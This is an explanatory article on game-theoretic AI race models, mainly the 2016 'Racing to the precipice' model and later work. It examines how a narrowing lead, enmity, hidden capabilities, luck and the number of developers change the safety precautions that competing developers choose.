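# AI race models in which a narrower lead increases risk-taking

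## What an AI race model is and the question it raises for publishing

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical description of several developers, which may be companies or states, competing to build a powerful AI system first. Each developer decides how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. Solving the model means finding decisions that are consistent with each other when every developer allows for what the others will do. The best-known example comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), in which the leading developer takes fewer precautions as the second one draws closer. A scientist who publishes a finding that helps the second developer catch up may therefore raise the chance of a disaster, even if the scientist meant the finding to make AI safer.

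### Safety against performance

All of these models rest on a trade-off between safety and performance. A company that spends three more months testing a system releases it three months later. Chips running safety experiments cannot train a stronger system at the same time. The trade-off takes a different form in each model. In the 2016 model, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) first set out in a technical report of the same title, a team's precautions are subtracted from its capability, and the team with the most left over finishes first. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states choose between the most capable version of a technology they can build and a weaker version they understand better. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose only their speed. Safety knowledge advances at a pace neither firm controls, and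 danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge.

A developer's capability is the skill, staff and hardware it brings to the race before it decides on precautions. The leader is the developer with the highest capability, and the follower is the developer with the second highest. The lead (Δ), also called the gap, is the difference in capability between them. A developer's safety level (s) runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). In the 2016 model, the safety level is also the probability that the developer's AI causes no disaster, so if the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster.

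How much a developer can gain by skimping on safety depends on the capability range (µ), the width of the interval from which the model draws capabilities. When the range is wide, developers usually differ so much in capability that skimping rarely changes who wins. When it is narrow, skimping can determine who wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the 2016 model through a parameter called decisiveness (m). When decisiveness is high, a developer with a small performance advantage almost always wins. When it is low, the weaker developer often wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low where researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high where a new technology improves on an existing one.

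### Why one developer's risk falls on everyone

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the atmosphere. His calculations contained mistakes, but Stafford and colleagues recount that the physicists remained uneasy until the Trinity test of 1945. They went ahead with the test anyway, having built the bomb partly because they feared Germany was building one too. If Teller had been right, Germany would have burned along with everyone else. That would have been a shared disaster, an outcome that one developer causes and that harms all of them.

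When a disaster would harm every developer, their incentives change in two ways. Being careful no longer keeps a developer safe, since a careless rival can ruin both. A developer that speeds up also gets the full advantage of arriving sooner but bears only part of the added danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this second effect the hazard externality. With three laboratories in the race, each takes into account roughly a third of the danger its own speed adds.

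Gan's model gives an idea of what such incentives might cost. Three racing laboratories pass from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, whereas a common rule on the share of computing power that goes into research would stretch the passage to 69 months. These figures follow from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Nor does the externality do all the work. The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, and Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe probability to that contest if development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but 44 percent if the chance is 25 percent. (Both figures average over the order in which one removes the two causes, which affects the answer.)

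The models use enmity (e, or η in some papers) to measure how bad a rival's safe victory is for a developer. At 0, the developer is as happy with the rival's success as with its own, so it has no reason to cut corners. At 1, it regards the rival's success as no better than a disaster. Stafford and colleagues illustrate the range with the example of a new American weapon. They think Britain would hardly give up safety to develop it first, while Russia might.

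### What a Nash equilibrium is

Almost all of these papers predict what the developers will do by finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each developer, where none would gain by changing only its own choice. John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for the developers.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a simple game in which two companies race over a number of rounds. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same kind of game, a safe round moves a company forward 1 step and an unsafe round 1.5, and the company in front at the end takes the prize. A company that wins through unsafe work may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. Suppose each company must choose to be always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe,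 each expects 59 points. If only one is safe, it expects 5.4 points and its unsafe rival expects 121.6. If both are unsafe, each expects 68. The figures for unsafe companies do not account for the possible setback.

If the chance of a setback is 30 percent, two safe companies get 59 points each, but either can raise its score to about 85 (70 percent of 121.6) by turning unsafe alone. That leaves the other with 5.4 points, which it can raise to about 48 by turning unsafe too. Neither company then gains by going back to safe work alone, since its score would drop to 5.4. Both companies being unsafe is the only Nash equilibrium, and each gets about 48 points instead of the 59 it would get if both were safe.

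Once the chance of a setback passes about 52 percent, a company facing a safe rival prefers to stay safe, so both companies being safe becomes an equilibrium too. Both being unsafe remains an equilibrium until the chance passes about 92 percent. Between those two levels, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

In this game the setback affects only the winner. Suppose instead that, if the winner had been unsafe, a single disaster could wipe out both companies with the same probability. A lone safe company would then lose its 5.4 points as often as its rival lost everything, so working safely would not protect it. It would remain an equilibrium for both companies to be unsafe at any risk below 100%.

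Real developers can set their precautions anywhere between none and full, so they would be unlikely to jump from one extreme to the other. Armstrong and colleagues describe a more gradual path to a similar outcome, in which each team reduces its safety a little at a time in response to the others doing the same, until no team gains by reducing it further.

What the developers know also affects where they stop. Under public information, each developer knows everyone's capability. Under private information, it knows only its own, and under no information, it knows nobody's. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the no-information case was close to reality, because research groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

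### Three claims about a close race

People who worry about close races may mean that the leader takes more risk when its lead shrinks, that the follower takes more risk when it is behind, or that the total probability of a disaster rises when the race is closer. One of these claims can be true in a model while another is false.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the leader wins eight races in ten and causes a disaster in 10 percent of its victories. The follower, desperate to catch up, wins the other two and causes a disaster in 60 percent of its victories. The overall chance of disaster is then 20 percent, and more than half of it comes from the follower. If the follower draws level, the former leader becomes less careful under the pressure, while the former follower becomes more careful because it now has a fair chance of winning without gambling. Suppose each now causes a disaster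 in 15 percent of its victories. The overall chance of disaster has fallen from 20 percent to 15, even though the leader took more risk as its lead shrank.

Suppose next that the follower had started so far back that it never won. Its recklessness would then have harmed nobody, so the initial chance of disaster would have been the leader's 10 percent, and catching up would have raised it to 15 percent. Whether catching up raises the risk therefore depends on how often a reckless follower wins and how each developer responds to the gap.

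The published models differ on this point. In the 2016 model, when capabilities are public, the leader always wins and its safety level depends on its lead. The follower doesn't cut precautions to compete because the danger isn't worth it. A shrinking lead therefore makes the leader less careful and the world less safe. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a shrinking lead increases the danger only if enmity is moderate or the follower is too weak to have much chance of winning. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, the follower cuts precautions to try to win, and the danger falls when it catches up. They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if the judges may well catch them, and those far behind give up. Runners a little way back are the most likely to cheat, because they have a chance of winning only if they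 cut a corner.

### From patent races to AI races

Economists studied races for a prize long before anyone applied them to AI. In the patent-race models of the 1970s and 1980s, firms spend money on research and the first to make a discovery takes the reward. Loury (1979) gave an early version in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, summarise it as a race in which only the first firm to innovate gets anything. In these early models, a firm's past research did not affect its present chance of a discovery, so no firm could take the lead.

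That changed with *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), where experience accumulates and a firm can build up an advantage. Firms in these races compete hard while they are nearly even, and the others drop out once one is far enough ahead. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) splits the race into two stages and lets firms vary their effort. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder still if the follower catches up, because the leader then has more to lose and the follower has more to win. This looks much like the later worry about AI, but the main harm from too much effort in a patent race is wasted money. These models don't include the possibility that a firm destroys its competitors by mistake.

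Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman introduced the shared disaster to race models in an eight-page report of October 2013 from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. The journal *AI and Society* published the model in 2016, and later papers usually cite that version. The 2016 abstract adds the caution that the results point to ways of making AI development safer if they hold in more realistic models.

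Much of the later work has tested that condition. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) lists some factors that researchers had found to matter by then, including what developers know about capabilities and the gap between the leader and its competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues built a model in which luck decides some races. Fudenberg and Koh built on patent-race models, in which firms watch each other and respond over time, and added a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

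### The publishing question

Suppose a safety team at a university finds a training method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably. The method also makes them more capable, because a system that does what its users ask can complete longer and harder tasks. The leader in the AI race found the same method a year earlier and kept it private, so the follower still does not have it. Should the team publish the method?

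If it does, the leader learns nothing new, the follower becomes more capable, and the lead narrows. This is a catch-up publication, meaning published research that raises a trailing developer's capability more than the leader's. In the 2016 model, the leader responds by taking fewer precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' account, the same paper might dissuade a follower that was about to gamble. Grossman and Shapiro had already considered a leader that shares its results with its rival, but their leader chooses to do so under a licence, whereas the leader here has no say.

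The method's safety benefit is a reason to publish it, though perhaps a weaker one than the team hopes. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a similar case, in which researchers make a safety breakthrough, tell every relevant company and government about it, and find some years later that AI systems are just as risky as before. This happens because of risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more chances with an activity when it becomes safer. The problem is mild with seat belts but may be worse with competing developers, because they can turn the whole safety gain into extra performance. If a developer already pushes performance as far as it practically can, a safer method simply lowers the risk.

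In practice, the team also probably does not know whether the leader already has the method. Fudenberg and Koh note that rivals often cannot see the gap between the capabilities AI firms have deployed and those they hold internally. If the leader lacks the method, publication helps both developers, and the lead may hardly change.

None of this is a general case for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries to reduce enmity, which always lowers risk in their model. Gan considers the extreme case where every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately. The laboratories then slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none of them can get ahead. Gan grants that real releases arrive late and that laboratories hold some research back. One university paper on one training method is even further from this extreme case.

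These effects can be compared using a developer's weight, which is the change in the probability of disaster per unit of capability that a publication gives that developer. If giving the follower one unit raises the probability of disaster by two percentage points, the follower's weight is two points per unit. If it lowers the probability, the weight is negative. The university team's paper gives capability only to the follower, so the team's decision depends on how the sign and size of the follower's weight compare with the method's direct effect on safety.

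## How a shrinking lead lowers safety in the 2016 model

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2016 model, the race takes place in a single step. A developer with capability c and safety level s has a score of c − s, and the race ends when the developer with the highest score builds its AI. That AI works as intended with probability s.

Subtracting safety from capability puts the two on the same scale. A developer that goes from full precautions to none gains one point of score. If the leader takes full precautions and its lead is 0.1, the follower can match the leader's score by giving up a tenth of its precautions. If the lead is more than 1, the follower can't catch up even by taking no precautions.

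Each developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Enmity (e) is the same for everyone. Suppose a rival is about to win with full precautions. A developer that lets this happen gets 1 − e, while one that wins instead at safety level s has an expected payoff of s. Enmity is therefore the largest risk of disaster (1 − s) that a developer would accept to beat a perfectly safe rival.

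By this measure, an enmity of 0.8 is extreme, since the developer would accept up to an 80 percent chance of disaster. By contrast, Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of it destroying the earth had come out above about three in a million, according to Polborn (2025) in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. If Compton was weighing that risk against a German victory that carried no such danger, his enmity was about 0.000003. Polborn doubts that anyone could have calculated the risk so exactly and suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate.

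### When the follower gives up

Suppose that capabilities are public and the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the follower has to reduce its own safety to slightly below s − Δ. It then wins, and expects a payoff of about s − Δ. If it concedes, the leader wins at safety level s and the follower expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

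The follower therefore does not try to overtake the leader as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues explain this result in one line, saying that winning would not make up for the extra risk the follower would have to take.

The follower has more reason to overtake a careful leader, because it can do so and still be fairly safe. If the leader is already careless, the follower has to be even more careless to win, so it would rather let the leader win and accept the risk from the leader's AI.

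If enmity is 0.8, a leader with a lead of 0.8 or more takes full precautions. With a lead of 0.4, its safety level is 0.5 and its chance of causing a disaster is 50 percent. With a lead of 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.125 and its chance of causing a disaster rises to 87.5 percent.

Such a small lead makes the leader reckless because the two developers keep undercutting each other's safety. Suppose both begin with full precautions and the lead is 0.1. The leader expects a payoff of 1 and the follower expects 0.2. If the follower reduces its safety to just under 0.9, it wins the race and expects almost 0.9. The leader can retake the lead by reducing its own safety slightly, and the follower can respond by cutting a little more. They stop when the leader's safety is 0.125 and the follower's is 0.025. The follower could still overtake by going slightly below 0.025, but it would gain nothing,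 because it already expects 0.025 from conceding (0.2 × 0.125). The leader still wins, but its expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.125, and the follower's has fallen from 0.2 to 0.025.

If each developer settles on one safety level instead of choosing at random, the leader wins every race. It can always match the follower's score while keeping Δ more safety, and it never prefers to concede because its own victory would be safer than the follower's and worth more to it. Since the follower never builds its AI, all of the danger comes from the precautions the leader gives up to keep the follower from overtaking.

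Developers ranked third or lower don't affect this. They would have to cut their safety further than the follower to win, so if overtaking isn't worthwhile for the follower, it isn't worthwhile for them.

When the lead is smaller than the enmity e, the leader's safety falls in proportion to the lead. At an enmity of 0.8, losing 0.1 of the lead lowers the leader's safety by 12.5 percentage points. When the lead is larger than e, a small loss doesn't affect safety, because the leader can still take full precautions. A follower that is very far behind can therefore catch up a good deal, for example by using published research, before the leader becomes less safe.

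### The average risk

To find the overall probability of a disaster, one needs to know how often narrow leads occur. Armstrong and colleagues draw the capability of each of n developers at random from the interval between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. They then average the risk over all the leads that could result. If µ is no larger than e, the probability of a disaster is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

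This formula follows from the average size of the lead. The n capabilities divide the interval into n + 1 stretches, each with an average length of µ/(n + 1), and the lead is the stretch between the two highest capabilities. The leader's safety is the lead divided by e, so its average safety is µ/(e(n + 1)) and the average risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

If µ is larger than e, the lead can exceed e, and dividing it by e then gives a safety level above 1. The maximum is 1, which means fully safe, so the formula above understates the risk. Adding (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n) corrects this.

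With a capability range of 1 and an enmity of 1, the average risk is 2/3 if there are two developers and 5/6 if there are five. The formulas depend only on the ratio of the capability range (µ) to enmity (e), so doubling the capability range has the same effect as halving enmity. The table gives the probability of a disaster for several values of that ratio.

| Capability range ÷ enmity | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers |
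|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 2 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| 4 | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 14% | 22% |

A wider capability range lowers risk by making close races rarer. If the range is twice the enmity, the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions in a quarter of races between two developers, but in only one in 32 races among five. Once the range is several times the enmity, doubling the range roughly halves the risk, because leads too narrow for full precautions occur about half as often.

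Armstrong and colleagues think that people can do little about the capability range, since it depends mostly on the technology, though they suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where developers gain little by taking risks. They are more hopeful about enmity, which they think governments and research groups could reduce by building trust, agreeing on common aims or merging their work into joint projects. With enough trust, developers might also agree to be safer than they would be at equilibrium.

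The percentages in the table come from a model in which the highest score always wins, however small the margin, so they are not forecasts of a real race. In this model, a tiny cut in safety can gain a developer the entire prize. If two developers are exactly level, each keeps undercutting the other until neither takes any precautions, and a disaster is certain. Real developers who are almost level would probably see the outcome as uncertain, so a small cut in safety would only slightly improve their chance of winning.

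### Other equilibria

This race has other Nash equilibria besides the one in which the leader's safety level is Δ/e. A losing follower gets the same payoff from every safety level at which it loses, but its choice affects the leader, which has to stay ahead of it.

Suppose the follower settles on a safety level f. The leader's best response is the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is f + Δ if this is no more than 1. (As is usual in such models, the leader wins ties.) The follower could overtake by going slightly below f, and would then expect about f. If it concedes, it expects (1 − e)(f + Δ). It has no reason to overtake as long as

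f ≤ (1 − e)(f + Δ), which simplifies to f ≤ (1 − e)Δ/e.

Any value of f from 0 up to this limit therefore gives an equilibrium. Adding Δ to both ends of this range shows that the leader's safety can be anywhere from Δ to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, for example, the leader's safety can be from 0.2 to 0.4. At the bottom of the range, the follower takes no precautions and still loses, but the leader has to give up 0.8 of its own precautions to stay in front. At the top, the follower's safety is 0.2.

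There are two good reasons to expect developers to end up near the top of the range. First, both are better off when the leader is safer, because the leader's expected payoff equals its own safety level and the follower's is a fixed fraction of that. Second, the lower equilibria depend on a follower that would regret winning. In the example, if the follower takes no precautions and the leader is slightly more careful than the follower expected, the follower wins and is certain to cause a disaster, when it could have conceded and expected a payoff of about 0.1. At the top of the range, the follower would be about equally well off whether it won or lost.

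These reasons aren't conclusive. A follower might take few precautions because its managers don't believe in the danger, or because it copied a reckless competitor. In either case, the leader would still have to respond to the follower.

A narrower lead lowers both ends of the range, so the main result holds if developers stay at the same relative position within it, but can fail if they move. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. The leader's safety could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 before the change and from 0.2 to 0.4 after it. If the developers move from the bottom of the first range to the top of the second, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.4 even though its lead has shrunk. The range is narrower when enmity is higher, and at an enmity of 1 there is only one equilibrium, with the leader's safety equal to its lead.

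Armstrong and colleagues' finding that reducing enmity always reduces risk holds if the leader's safety is Δ/e, the top of its range. At the bottom, the leader's safety is Δ, and enmity makes no difference. With two developers and a capability range of 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average risk from 67 percent to 42 percent if developers stay at the top, but leaves it at 67 percent if they stay at the bottom. In the latter case, building trust would help only if it also persuaded the follower to stop taking needless risks.

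### More developers

Under public information, adding developers always raises the average risk, because another developer tends to bring the top two closer together. If the capability range is 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two developers and 1/6 with five. The chance that the lead is below 0.1 is 19 percent with two developers and 41 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues write in the abstract of their journal article that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. The public-information case is slightly different. Going from two developers to five adds 8 percentage points to the risk of disaster when the capability range is half the enmity, 25 points when it is twice the enmity, and 12 points when it is ten times the enmity. When skill matters very little, disaster is already so likely that extra developers can't add much risk.

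In this model, the number of developers affects safety only by changing the lead. If a newcomer ranks third, the leader's safety doesn't change. If the newcomer ranks second, the lead narrows and the leader becomes less safe. If it ranks first, the old leader becomes the follower, and the new lead may be wider or narrower than the old one.

Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging groups to merge, but the effect on safety depends on which groups merge. If the leader and the follower merge, the new developer is probably well ahead of whoever was third and can be safer. A merger between the fourth and fifth developers doesn't change the risk unless it lifts them into the top two. If it makes them a strong second, it narrows the lead and raises the risk.

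Adding competitors can also increase risk even if the gap between the top two stays the same. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people can. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When a fixed amount of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. In the 2016 model, by contrast, extra developers add no danger if the lead stays the same.

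In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe this model as a richer version of the earlier "static" race, in which developers choose once and can't respond to what the others do. In the richer model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

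The critical number also determines whether giving every firm more resources is dangerous. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They can make a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed, but they make it more likely when the number of firms is above the critical number. In the 2016 model, by contrast, raising every developer's capability by the same amount doesn't affect safety, because the lead stays the same. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

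Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that commitments can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly promises to move slowly and spend more on safety should lead its rivals to slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

A leader in the 2016 model might also want to make a promise of this kind, even though it would then lose the race. In the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.1, a leader bound to full precautions would lose to a follower with a safety level of just under 0.9. The leader's expected payoff would be about 0.18, compared with 0.125 if it won the race without the promise. The chance of a disaster would fall from 87.5 percent to about 10 percent. But the promise would have to be impossible to break. Once the follower had cut its safety to 0.9, the leader could win by slightly reducing its own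 precautions, and it would be strongly tempted to do so.

Gan gives another reason why more competitors might be dangerous. When there are more laboratories, each bears a smaller share of the danger that its own speed adds, so each has more reason to hurry. Gan's proof assumes that adding laboratories doesn't change the total danger from a given level of research effort. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed danger of its own, the laboratories may devote less of their computing power to research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

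Polborn, who also co-wrote the AGI paper, reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 with a different model. Each developer releases an AI and decides how tightly to restrict what it may do. Looser restrictions make an AI more competitive, but whether there is a catastrophe depends on the least restricted AI. In equilibrium, all the developers choose the same level of restriction, and the developer that most wants to win determines how loose that level can be.

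In this model, a race between two developers can be less safe than a race among three or more. When a developer slightly loosens its restrictions, its chance of winning improves, but by less when it has more rivals. If the improvement is 0.25 with two developers, it is about 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five. The developer has as much to lose from a catastrophe however many rivals it has, so with more rivals it has less reason to take the risk.

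Polborn notes that this argument works when the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. His equilibrium condition shows that two is the most dangerous number of developers if none of them values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. If at least one does, three developers are more dangerous than two.

The two models differ partly because only the winner releases an AI in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so only the winner's precautions matter. Polborn's developers also start with equal capability, so none of them has a lead to protect. His result therefore doesn't contradict the claim that a narrower lead makes the leader less safe, but it does show that evidence about races with many developers can be a poor guide to races with a narrow lead. A publication that helps the follower brings the top two developers closer together without changing the number of developers.

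## What changes when rivals' abilities are hidden or luck decides the winner

The rule that the leader's safety equals Δ/e depends on every developer knowing the others' capabilities and on the highest score always winning. Both conditions probably fail in real races, because companies and governments hide much of what they can do and a weaker research group sometimes wins.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

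Armstrong and colleagues also solved their model for the case where no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n developers are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, because it gets s rather than (1 − e)s. The cut therefore gains it εes/µ. The cost is the extra danger in races it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The developer has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the cost, so

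s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With two developers, an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 2, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If one of them cut its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50 percent to about 55 percent, but a tenth of its victories would end in disaster, so its expected payoff would fall from 0.5 to about 0.49. With five developers, safety in the same race falls to 0.4, because each developer wins only one race in five and so has less to lose by being careless.

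### When each developer knows only its own capability

A developer that knows its own capability x can choose its level of safety accordingly. Stronger developers are more likely to win, so they have more to lose from carelessness. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a stronger developer always has a higher score, because otherwise it could do better by discarding some of its capability. A developer then wins if all its rivals are weaker, which happens with probability (x/µ)^(n−1).

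If the developer cuts its safety by ε, it draws level with rivals whose capability is higher by ε/(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The cut carries it past more rivals than ε alone would suggest, because stronger rivals spend part of their extra capability on safety and their scores are bunched together. Setting the gain from the cut equal to its cost gives

es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x.

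A safety level proportional to capability satisfies this equation:

s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

With two developers and an enmity of 1, each developer's safety is half its capability. If the capability range is 2, the stronger developer has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. If the developers knew each other's capabilities, the risk in the same race would be 5/12.

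The table compares the three cases for two developers.

| Enmity | Capability range | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Knowing that a rival is close is dangerous because both developers then know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. With an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 2, two developers with capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7 choose safety levels of 0.9 and 0.85 if each knows only its own capability. The leader wins, with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. If they learn each other's capability and nothing else changes, the leader, only 0.1 ahead, lowers its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of a disaster rises to 90 percent.

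Learning a rival's capability can also make a race safer. A developer with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if it doesn't know how strong its rival is. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.2, it can take full precautions and still win.

The capability range partly determines which effect matters more on average. Under private information, the winner is careless only if it is weak, which requires every other developer to be weak too. Under public information, the winner is careless if the follower is close behind. When the range is wide, two developers are less likely to both be weak than to be close together. Doubling the range from 2 to 4 at an enmity of 1 cuts the private-information risk to a quarter, but only roughly halves the public-information risk.

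Extra developers can make a race safer under private information, which never happens under public information. At an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 2, increasing the number of developers from two to five raises the risk from 19 percent to 44 percent. At a range of 5, the same increase lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because it is very unlikely that all five developers are weak.

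Private information also removes the link between the lead and the leader's safety. The leader bases its precautions on its own capability and its general expectations about rivals, so it doesn't change them if the follower secretly catches up. Many real races probably fall between private and public information. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, for example, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment delay.

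### When openness is safer than secrecy

In the table, public information is safer than private information when enmity is 0.5 and the capability range is 0.5 or 1. The gap grows as enmity falls. When enmity is 0.1 and the range is 1, the risk is about 39 percent under private information and 10 percent under public information.

Developers in that race take a lot of risk even though they hardly mind losing. One with a capability of 0.1, for example, has an equilibrium safety level of only 0.09. But it wins only if its rival is weaker still, and such a rival would have an average safety level of about 0.05, so the developer does better to win carelessly than to let the rival win. Slightly more capable developers then have to limit their own safety to stay ahead of it, and so on up the scale. Under public information, the follower can see that the leader is both stronger and safer, so it is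 happy to concede when enmity is low.

At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas put the changeover at a capability range of about 1.67. (The condition that Emery-Xu and colleagues print for this comparison has a cube where the formulas give a square, and would put it at about 2.4.)

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to share information about their capabilities when enmity and the capability range are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust developers need to reach agreements. Their advice is also hard to apply, because the model measures the capability range in units of the performance lost by taking full precautions, and nobody has a good estimate of that loss for advanced AI. A regulator that misjudged it could recommend secrecy in a race where openness would be safer.

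### Adding luck

Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write in *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of their research, that the Soviets had already discovered that graphite would work but failed to apply it to their own lagging programme. In the 2016 model, nothing like this could affect the outcome, because the developer with the highest score always wins.

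Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose peer-reviewed paper appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, instead let the score determine the probability of winning. If one of two developers has a score d points higher than the other, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is decisiveness. When m is 0, every race is a coin toss. When m is 4, a developer with an advantage of 0.1 wins 60 percent of the time, and when m is 20, it wins 88 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the 2016 one.

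Luck also determines which of the 2016 model's many equilibria to expect under public information. Once the follower sometimes wins, its own safety matters to it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues show that there is then only one equilibrium in which the developers don't randomise. As decisiveness grows, the leader's safety in this equilibrium approaches Δ/e, the top of the range in the 2016 model. This is a better reason for setting the leader's safety at Δ/e than any within the 2016 model.

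They also prove that under private or no information, higher decisiveness always increases risk, unless the risk is zero. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety barely improves a developer's chance of winning, so the cut isn't worth the danger. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher when decisiveness is extremely high than when it is close to zero. In their simulations, the risk rises steeply with decisiveness, then falls slightly once decisiveness passes about 20.

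Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information, but whether public information is safer than private depends on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44. At these values, the 2016 model gives a risk of about 49 percent with either private or public information. In their example, public information is safer than private when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

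When everyone's capability is public and luck plays no part, the leader in the model cuts safety just enough to score slightly higher than the follower. Because their scores are so close, adding a little luck makes the leader's victory much less certain, so cutting safety helps it less and it becomes more careful. When capabilities are private, the scores are usually further apart, so the same amount of luck has less effect.

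Emery-Xu and colleagues say in their summary that public information is the most dangerous case only if the race is highly decisive. In their example, though, public information can become the more dangerous option while the outcome is still quite uncertain. At a decisiveness of 6, a developer with an advantage of 0.1 loses 35 percent of the time.

The summary also uses luck to explain why leading AI laboratories regularly published their results while continuing to invest in safety, which the 2016 model seems to get wrong. That explanation may be right, but the 2016 model also predicts high safety when enmity is low or the capability range is wide, so the laboratories' behaviour doesn't show that luck is the reason.

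The historical cases in the paper are weak evidence at most. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb would require, and the United States then spent heavily to build one quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as rising decisiveness leading to less caution. But the United States was also at war by then, which would have raised enmity.

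Their example of hidden capabilities is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly. In 1961 it discovered that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This shows how a country that wrongly thinks it is behind may rush. But the Americans were competing to build more missiles, whereas the model is about a race to be first in which haste could harm both sides.

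### When the loser's precautions also matter

In the 2016 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a developer may run dangerous tests before losing the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety level (weight γ) and the loser's (weight 1 − γ). The original model corresponds to γ = 1, and at γ = 0.5 both safety levels count equally.

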